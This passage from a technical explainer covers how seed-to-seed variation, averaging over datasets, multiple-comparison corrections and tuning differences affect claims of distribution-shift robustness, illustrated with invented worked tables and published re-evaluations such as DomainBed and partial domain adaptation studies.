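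Other recent results are mixed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in how labels depend on the source of the data, such as the hospital. In-distribution worst-group accuracy poorly predicted worst-group accuracy under shift, which changed almost linearly with the size of the shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers, which model how the inputs arise, followed the same line as ordinary classifiers on some benchmarks and lay above it on others. For language models, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) related losses on different datasets and found that the pretraining data determined the trend, while architecture and model size had little effect. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that more diverse training data was the main way to depart from the line.

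### Seed spread and small gains

An effective robustness of 1 or 2 points may be smaller than the variation between seeds. Suppose the line predicts 63% under shift, and five runs of a new method average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error is 0.67 points, so the 95% interval for effective robustness is 1.2 ± 1.9 points, even if the line's prediction is exact. A single run could easily have given any value from −1.8 to 4.2.

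The risk of mistaking seed variation for an improvement depends on the dataset. Jordan estimated that real differences between seeds on ImageNet-V2 have a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, so they are very unlikely to produce a 1.5-point gain there. On D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images, where the standard deviation was 2.4 points, a 2-point gain from one run is very weak evidence of an improvement.

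Taori and colleagues drew an interval for each model and a bootstrap band around the line. The model intervals cover the uncertainty from a finite test set but not the variation from retraining. To include that variation, researchers can calculate ρ for each run from its two accuracies, then compute the spread. They should add the line's uncertainty separately because all the runs share it.

### Averaging within each run

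Averaging over datasets can reduce the effect of the seed, but usually by less than one might expect. Let X_d be a run's score on dataset d, and let A be the run's average over D datasets. In any one run, A differs from its long-run mean by the sum of the D deviations, divided by D. Squaring the sum gives a square for each dataset and twice a product for each pair. Averaging over runs turns the squares into variances and the products into covariances:

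Var(A) = (1/D²) · [ Σ_d Var(X_d) + 2 · Σ_{d<e} Cov(X_d, X_e) ]

If every dataset has the same variance V and the average correlation between datasets is r, the variance of the average over D datasets is (V/D) · (1 + (D − 1) · r). Averaging over four uncorrelated datasets therefore halves the standard deviation, while averaging over datasets with a correlation of 1 doesn't reduce it.

A run's scores on different test sets are often correlated because they come from the same trained weights. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), networks learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. Two of the five seeds for the best CLIP ResNet-50 did much worse than the others on all three shifted test sets, even though the runs differed only in how the training data was split into batches. The correlation can also be weak, as it was between scores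 on different corruptions for D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s.

The next table shows five invented runs in which two seeds do badly everywhere.

| Run | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 72 | 53 | 61 | 62 |
| 3 | 71 | 51 | 61 | 61 |
| 4 | 64 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| 5 | 63 | 41 | 55 | 53 |
| Mean | 68 | 48 | 58 | 58 |

The variances on the three datasets are 17.5, 24 and 14. If the scores within a run were independent, the average would have a variance of 55.5/9, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a standard error of 1.1. But the five averages in the last column have a standard deviation of 4.2 points and a standard error of 1.9. Ignoring the covariances would make the result look almost twice as precise as it is.

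Researchers should therefore average the dataset scores within each run first, then calculate the spread of those averages across runs, which includes the covariances automatically. The same order works for other summaries, such as the worst score or the mCE.

### Seed spread and dataset spread

The standard deviation of 4.2 points measures chance variation in the pipeline. If someone trained it again, its average over these three datasets would typically change by about that much. The dataset means of 68, 48 and 58% have a standard deviation of 10 points, which measures how strongly performance depends on the shift.

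Pooling all 15 scores gives 58 ± 9.3, but the 9.3 combines variation between seeds with variation between datasets, so it measures neither on its own. A reader might conclude that retraining could easily lower a score by 9 points, when most of the spread comes from dataset 2 being harder than dataset 1. Replacing dataset 2 with an easier one would shrink the spread without making training any more repeatable.

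Differences between datasets can be far larger than other kinds of variation. In *Latent Undertow*, the probes' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Neither figure measures the effect of the seed.

### Shifts that the benchmarks leave out

More seeds cannot make up for missing kinds of shift. Suppose the three datasets in the example were a random sample from a large population of shifts. The variance of the estimated average over that population would be roughly

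10²/3 + 4.2²/5 = 33.3 + 3.5 = 36.8

More runs would reduce only the 3.5. Even with a thousand runs, the standard error would be about 5.8 points, because there are only three datasets.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because researchers do not draw benchmarks at random. They use shifts that they can simulate, collect or download, and some keep only data that cause errors. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on it was close to chance for models less accurate than a ResNet-50 and rose steeply among more accurate ones. This sharp bend comes from using a ResNet-50 to filter the images. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak guide to robustness to natural ones, so adding more simulated corruptions would do little to make up for missing natural shifts.

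Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the usual choice of benchmarks leaves out an important kind of shift. They derive conditions under which a test can show that a model relies on unstable cues, such as a background that usually accompanies an animal. Under those conditions, models' accuracy in distribution should not have a strong positive correlation with their accuracy under shift, but on most of the leading benchmarks they examined, it does. If they are right, a method that removes reliance on such cues could appear to give no benefit on these benchmarks, however many times researchers repeat the training.

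The choice of datasets can also change which factor seems to matter most. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studied how well detectors identify unfamiliar inputs, rather than accuracy, using 56 models and four categories of such inputs. Leaving out the hardest category reduced the share of variance due to category to 6.59% and raised the share due to particular pairings of model and detector to 33.36%. Detectors had done poorly on the hardest category regardless of the model, which had masked how much their performance on the other categories depended on the model.

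### Many methods on many datasets

Testing more methods on more datasets also makes it more likely that some method will win by chance. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ordinary training, on seven datasets. Comparing each of the other eight with ordinary training on every dataset takes 56 tests. If no algorithm truly differed from ordinary training, one would expect 2.8 false positives at the 5% significance level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁶, or 94%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the state of the art across the datasets.

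The *Bonferroni correction* is a simple remedy that divides the significance level by the number of tests. With the 56 tests here, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/56, or about 0.0009. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives to at most 5%, even when the tests are correlated because they share runs.

The stricter threshold lowers power. In the formula for the number of runs, 1.96 becomes 3.32, so each method needs about 2.2 times as many runs to keep the same power. Detecting a 2-point difference on the pixelated images would take about 50 runs per method instead of 23. With only 23, power would fall from 80% to about 31%. Researchers can reduce the number of extra runs by choosing one main summary in advance, such as the average within each run. That leaves eight tests, which need about 1.6 times as many runs as a single test for the same power.

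Corrections milder than Bonferroni are common when there are many tests. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) lists raw and adjusted p-values for whether each image distortion changed people's accuracy. The smallest raw value shown, 0.00154, became 0.00250 after adjustment. A Bonferroni correction for the 22 or more distortions tested would have raised it to at least 0.034. The smaller increase is typical of corrections that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false positives. These corrections keep more power than Bonferroni but allow some false positives.

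Researchers should report the result on every dataset alongside whatever summary they choose, and give the spread across runs for each. For the five invented runs, they would report 68 ± 4.2, 48 ± 4.9 and 58 ± 3.7 for the three datasets and 58 ± 4.2 for the average, where ± gives the standard deviation across runs. A reader whose own data resemble dataset 2 would then know to expect about 48%.

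## How repeated runs change conclusions about robustness

Repeating the training can overturn or weaken a conclusion about robustness, especially when the claimed gain is small compared with the spread between runs on the same test set. In published re-evaluations, the effect of the repeated runs is often hard to isolate because the researchers usually also changed how they tuned the methods.

### A worked example

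Suppose researchers train a wildlife classifier five times with a new augmentation and five times without it, pairing the runs by data split. They test every model on corrupted photographs, sketches and photographs from new camera locations. The table gives invented accuracy gains in percentage points.

| Run | Corruptions | Sketches | New locations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
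| 2 | 3.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 95% interval | 1.9 to 3.5 | −0.9 to 1.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | 0.3 to 1.4 |

From run 1 alone, the researchers would have reported clear gains on two datasets and almost no loss on the third. From run 2 alone, they would have reported that the augmentation helps with corruptions and hurts everywhere else.

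The intervals come from the usual t formula. On corruptions, the five gains have a standard deviation of 0.68 points, so the standard error is 0.68/√5, or 0.305. Multiplying by 2.78 gives an interval of 0.85 points either side of the mean. The gain on corruptions is clear. On sketches, the gain in run 1 was mostly luck. The true effect there could be anywhere from a loss of nearly a point to a gain of 1.5 points. If it is 0.3 points, the researchers would need about 76 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

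On new locations, run 1 showed the smallest loss of the five runs. The mean loss is small, but the loss varies so little between runs that the interval for the mean excludes zero. The average over the three datasets is still positive, at 0.8 points, and its interval also excludes zero. Someone who read only the average would adopt the augmentation even for a classifier they planned to use at new locations, where the augmentation probably makes it worse.

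The researchers made three comparisons, so they should also correct for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier for five pairs from 2.78 to 3.96, and the intervals become 1.5 to 3.9 for corruptions, −1.4 to 2.0 for sketches and −1.02 to 0.02 for new locations. Only the gain on corruptions is still clear. The loss on new locations has a p-value of 0.019, just above the corrected threshold of 0.017.

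Accuracy at new locations fell in all five runs, and the corrected interval barely includes zero, so it would be a mistake to report that the augmentation does no harm there. Five more pairs with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to between −0.8 and −0.2. The researchers could reasonably report a clear gain on corruptions, no detectable effect on sketches and a probable small loss at new locations.

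### Specialised methods against ordinary training

The best-known re-evaluation in this field is a comparison of nine algorithms on the DomainBed test suite. Most of these algorithms were designed for *domain generalisation*, which means learning from several sources of data to do well on a source not used in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who ran the comparison, tried the same number of randomly drawn settings for every algorithm and repeated the whole comparison three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time.

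Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022) report in *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method that beat ordinary training by more than 1 percentage point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless its designers specify how to choose its settings.

Repeated runs showed that differences of a few tenths of a point meant little. They probably did not cause the main change, which was that ordinary training did better than earlier papers had suggested. Careful implementation and tuning systematically raise scores, while averaging over seeds only makes them more reliable. DomainBed changed the settings and the seeds together, so its results cannot show exactly how much each contributed.

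Later studies mostly agree that no specialised algorithm is reliably better than ordinary training, although Wiles and colleagues found that such an algorithm can still do well on a particular dataset. Naganuma and colleagues' results suggest the choice of pretrained network matters more than the choice of algorithm. If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right about the usual benchmarks, ordinary training may be competitive partly because of the shifts researchers test.

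### Unstable results in partial domain adaptation

Salvador and colleagues examined a related task, *partial domain adaptation*, in which a model learns from labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and the target contains only some of the source's classes. They reimplemented six specialised methods, added ordinary training on the labelled source images alone, and ran each with three seeds.

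Salvador and colleagues used two collections, Office-Home and VisDA. Office-Home has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, which give 12 source-target pairs. VisDA has synthetic and real images, and either kind can be the source. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent, plus or minus the standard deviation across seeds, for ordinary training and four of the methods. For these results, they chose the settings and the final model using the target images' labels, which a real user would not have.

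| Method | Office-Home, average | VisDA, synthetic to real | VisDA, real to synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9 ± 0.3 | 51.9 ± 1.4 | 67.1 ± 2.1 |
| PADA | 63.7 ± 0.3 | 49.3 ± 8.4 | 59.8 ± 6.2 |
| AR | 72.7 ± 0.3 | 76.3 ± 4.5 | 71.4 ± 5.5 |
| JUMBOT | 77.2 ± 0.4 | 90.6 ± 0.5 | 77.5 ± 3.3 |
| MPOT | 77.3 ± 0.5 | 87.2 ± 2.3 | 86.7 ± 7.8 |

PADA's results show how much a single run can mislead. Its best seed on the synthetic-to-real task reached 58.0%, about 6 points above the average for ordinary training, but its mean over three seeds was 2.5 points below ordinary training. The paper that introduced PADA reported VisDA results from a single run.

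These results do not show whether JUMBOT or MPOT is better. They are almost equal on Office-Home, each leads on one of the two VisDA tasks, and three seeds are too few to make either lead clear. Both beat ordinary training by more than 35 points on the synthetic-to-real task, a gap too large for seed variation to plausibly remove.

The spread was even wider when Salvador and colleagues chose models with few or no target labels. When they favoured models with confident predictions, a method called SAFN averaged 29.9% on the synthetic-to-real task, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. With one labelled target image per class, another method, BA3US, had a standard deviation of 29.8 points on one Office-Home task, so at least one of its three runs probably failed badly. The spread partly reflects how the models were chosen, as well as the seed's effect on training. In each run, they also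 used the same unreliable rule to choose which checkpoint to keep, so a different seed could lead to a bad choice as well as a different model.

### Telling seeds from tuning

In this re-evaluation, accuracy fell by up to 30 points because of how the model and its settings were chosen, not because of variation between seeds. On Office-Home, MPOT scored 77.3% when Salvador and colleagues used the target labels to choose its settings and final model. It scored 46.9% when they used a rule that needs no labels and favours models that put similar target images in the same class. Both figures have standard deviations of about half a point, so more seeds would only have measured the drop more precisely.

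Tuning and implementation probably also explain most of the change in a published comparison between MPOT and JUMBOT. The original papers reported Office-Home averages of 78.0% for MPOT and 75.5% for JUMBOT, a lead of 2.5 points for MPOT. In the re-evaluation, the lead shrank to less than 0.2 points, mainly because JUMBOT improved by 1.7 points. An unlucky seed is a less likely explanation for that improvement. Although JUMBOT's published figure came from one run per task, its average in the re-evaluation had a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.4 points. That estimate rests on three seeds and could be well off.

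Small differences in architecture can matter even more. Replacing a non-linear layer near SAFN's output with a linear one lowered its Office-Home average from 74.7% to 63.3%. Researchers who copied SAFN's published score into a table of methods with linear layers would have credited SAFN with an advantage that came partly from the non-linear layer.

Salvador and colleagues also did not tune the methods equally in their re-evaluation. They searched a grid of settings for each method, and methods with more settings to tune had larger grids. MPOT had 240 combinations, compared with 5 for PADA. They defend this by saying that users want the best result each method can give. But the top two methods on Office-Home had by far the largest grids, and some of their lead may reflect the extra search.

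Seeds can also affect which settings tuning selects. Salvador and colleagues trained each combination of settings only once during the search, so a lucky seed could make poor settings look good. On VisDA, PADA averaged 56.8% with settings chosen without target labels and 54.6% with settings chosen using all the target labels, which should have helped. They attribute this result to bad luck in the single search run. Retraining the few best candidates with new seeds would reduce this risk.

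To separate the effect of the seed from the effect of tuning, researchers can first retrain the published method and its baseline several times with their original settings. This shows whether the published gap could have come from the seed. They can then tune both methods with equal budgets and repeat the runs. Any further change in the gap comes from tuning. Few re-evaluations include both steps, because doing so roughly doubles the compute required.

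### Many comparisons against one baseline run

Large experiments often use one fixed seed because repeating every combination would take too much computing time. In *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026) tested whether artificial images improve YOLOv11, a program that finds objects in photographs. They used six image generators, seven amounts of artificial data, three datasets and two ways of initialising the network, for a total of 252 augmented training runs, all with seed 0. They used three seeds only to check a few representative comparisons.

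The test images were real photographs from the same sources as the real training images, so the experiment measures in-distribution performance. The same difficulty with seeds would arise on shifted data. For networks trained from scratch, the best gains relative to the baseline's detection score were 7.6% on pedestrians and 30.6% on potted plants. The gains were marginal on traffic signs and for networks that started from pretrained weights.

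Within each combination of dataset and initialisation, Marian and colleagues compared 42 augmented runs with one baseline run. If that baseline run performed poorly by chance, all 42 gains would be too high. An improvement in nearly every comparison might therefore be weaker evidence than it appears, because it partly repeats one chance result. The remedy that needs the least compute is to rerun the baseline, since each new run makes all 42 comparisons more reliable.

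The largest of 42 gains is also likely to be an overestimate. If the 42 augmented pipelines were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would typically lie about 2.2 standard deviations above their shared mean. A gain of 30.6% may be too large for this effect to explain, but a marginal gain may not be. Retraining the winning combination with new seeds and excluding the run used to select it gives a fairer estimate.

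Rankings are also unstable in out-of-distribution detection, a separate task. The pairing effects in *One Model, Many Behaviors* imply that the best detector on one trained model may do worse than other detectors on another model. The models in that study differ in more than their seeds, so the results do not isolate the effect of the seed. Still, testing several detectors on a single trained model is a weak basis for recommending one.

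### Gains that exceeded the spread

Some gains have remained clear across repeated runs. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) tried to stop image classifiers from relying on the background. Their method computes a *relevance map*, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, and then fine-tunes the network to give the background less weight and the object more. The fine-tuning uses only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

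The method was applied to seven pretrained networks, and the fine-tuning was repeated with three seeds, each with a different random choice of 500 classes. For three of the networks, the table shows the accuracy before fine-tuning and the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy afterwards.

| Test images | ViT-B | AR-S | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 81.5 → 80.3 ± 0.1 | 81.4 → 79.8 ± 0.2 | 80.8 → 80.6 ± 0.2 |
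| ImageNet-V2 | 71.1 → 70.1 ± 0.3 | 69.9 → 69.4 ± 0.2 | 69.7 → 69.3 ± 0.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0 → 23.6 ± 0.7 | 13.0 → 18.3 ± 0.8 | 12.9 → 17.2 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 → 41.7 ± 0.6 | 34.3 → 39.1 ± 0.4 | 31.4 → 35.9 ± 0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8 → 36.1 ± 0.3 | 31.2 → 34.1 ± 0.2 | 30.9 → 32.7 ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 → 36.3 ± 0.1 | 32.8 → 33.6 ± 0.1 | 31.2 → 31.2 ± 0.3 |

With three runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. All seven networks gained more than that on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and three sets of artificially moved, rotated or resized objects. AR-S on ImageNet-A has one of the widest spreads, but the interval for its gain is still about 3.3 to 7.3 points.

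Chefer and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that the original result lies outside the range of the repeated runs on all the shifted datasets. On ImageNet-Sketch, DeiT-B did not improve, and the smaller DeiT-S rose from 28.8 to 29.0 ± 0.2, which could easily be chance. The other networks also gained less on sketches. Chefer and colleagues suggest this is because sketches often have a plain background or none, so the network has less to unlearn.

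The repeated runs also confirm the method's losses in accuracy. Six of the seven networks lost accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, and six did on ImageNet-V2. For ViT-B, the loss of 1.2 points on validation images is many times the spread of 0.1. As in the worked example, whether the method is worth using depends on which of these datasets most resembles the images it will be used on.

Chefer and colleagues list the original accuracy only once, which is reasonable here. Every fine-tuning run of a given network started from the same pretrained weights, which give the same predictions each time, so the baseline doesn't vary between runs. The experiment shows that the method reliably improves these particular networks, but not how much the gain would vary if someone repeated the pretraining. Still, the results were similar on seven different networks, so one lucky set of pretrained weights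 is unlikely to explain them.

Smaller claims from the same paper are less secure. When Chefer and colleagues removed the part of the method that increases the weight on the object, DeiT-B's accuracy changed by 0.1 points on ObjectNet and 0.2 on ImageNet-R. Those changes come from single-seed comparisons and are smaller than the spread across seeds, which was 0.2 points on ObjectNet and 0.3 on ImageNet-R.

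### A steady gain of uncertain size

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report a gain that appeared with every seed but varied widely in size. Early in training, their method keeps the half of the filters in a network's first layers whose outputs change least when the input image is corrupted. It replaces the other half with altered copies of those it kept, made by randomly shuffling the filters' channels and flipping or transposing them. In the main experiments, these filters stay fixed for the rest of training.

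To test the effect of the seed, they trained a ResNet-18 with the method eight times. They also tested it on ImageNetV2-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to the ImageNet-V2 photographs. The baseline, a ResNet-18 without the method, had an accuracy of 32.9% on ImageNet-C, 24.4% on ImageNetV2-C and 69.2% on clean ImageNet images. The table shows how much each run differed from that baseline, in percentage points.

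| Run | Change on ImageNet-C | Change on ImageNetV2-C | Change on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.3 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | +2.2 | +2.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| 4 | +2.4 | +2.2 | −0.7 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| 6 | +2.1 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | +2.9 | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| 8 | +4.7 | +4.5 | −0.7 |

On ImageNet-C, the mean is 35.4%, which is 2.5 points above the listed baseline. The gains range from 1.3 points in run 1 to 4.7 points in run 8, so a paper that reported only run 8 would have claimed more than three times the gain of one that reported only run 1. Yang and colleagues describe the results as having "minimal variance", which is true of accuracy on clean images, where the standard deviation is 0.14 points. On ImageNet-C, the standard deviation is 1.0 points, but it would be 0.5 without run 8.

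Test-set noise cannot explain the spread, because the runs that did well on ImageNet-C also did well on ImageNetV2-C, which contains different photographs. The correlation is 0.99 with or without run 8. Some seeds therefore produced networks that were better at handling these corruptions. The random shuffling of the fixed filters might be one reason, but Yang and colleagues did not vary it separately. The near-perfect correlation also means that the second dataset adds almost no independent evidence about how the method varies.

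The uncertainty in the gain depends on the baseline, which has only one reported score. If 32.9% were the baseline's exact long-run mean, the 95% interval for the gain would be 1.7 to 3.3 points. But retraining the baseline could have given a different score, unlike in Chefer and colleagues' experiment, where the starting networks were fixed. If 32.9% comes from a single run, and the baseline varies as much between runs as the new method does, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 5 points. A few more baseline runs would have settled the width, but it is probably closer to that of the narrow interval, since Mintun and colleagues' five runs with Stylized-ImageNet had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points on ImageNet-C.

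The comparisons between versions of the method are much weaker. Yang and colleagues tried six ways of altering the copied filters and chose the one with the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C. The six scores range from 34.9 to 35.6%, and each appears to come from one run. With a standard deviation of 1.0, one would need about 32 runs of each version to detect a 0.7-point difference reliably. The default version scores 34.3, 34.8, 34.9 and 35.6% in different tables of the paper. Bigger differences are more believable, such as the fall to 28.2% when they kept only 5% of the filters.

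Running eight seeds also doesn't show whether the gain carries over to other corruptions. Yang and colleagues chose the steady filters by changing the contrast of images and adding noise, and ImageNet-C includes both changes. They also tested their method on new corruptions that Mintun and colleagues had designed to differ from those in ImageNet-C. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, the method reduced the mean corruption error from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on the new corruptions. For a plain ResNet-50, the error fell by 4.3 on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 on the new corruptions.

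Results on real bad weather were mixed. Yang and colleagues used the method in six networks that label every part of a street scene, and tested them on photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Changes in the average score ranged from −0.3 to +3.8 points, and four of the six networks changed by no more than 0.3 points in either direction. They report one score per network, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

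### When a few runs are enough

Large effects often do not need many runs. If both methods have a standard deviation of σ across runs, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, so a gap larger than about 2.8σ is statistically significant at the 5% level. On ImageNet-R, σ is about 0.2 points and the augmentation gains 10.7 points, nearly twenty times that threshold, so one run of each method would have been enough to show that the augmentation helps.

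The same rule gives very different thresholds in other cases. On D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images, σ is 2.4 points, so the threshold is nearly 7. If two methods varied as much as PADA did on the synthetic-to-real task, the threshold would be about 23 points. A gain of 5 points would be clear on ImageNet-R, doubtful on pixelated images and almost meaningless for methods as unstable as PADA.

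Researchers who have only one run of each method can borrow an estimate of σ from repeated runs of a similar pipeline on the same test set, but the new method's results may vary more than that pipeline's. The standard deviation estimated from Yang and colleagues' first seven runs was 0.5 points, and adding the eighth run doubled it. With a borrowed estimate, it is safer to trust only gaps well above the threshold.

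The gap must also come from a comparison that the researchers planned in advance. If they tried dozens of variants and reported the best, part of the gap is luck, and the threshold is too low. Unequal tuning or a different architecture can also produce a large gap. Running more seeds will not remove that gap, even though the method did not cause it.

A few runs can show that a method helps on average without showing that it is reliable. Suppose a method usually gains 10 points, but one run in ten fails badly. The chance of seeing no failures is 73% with three runs and 59% with five. Researchers would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Someone who will train the model once and deploy it may care more about the risk of failure than about the exact size of the average gain.
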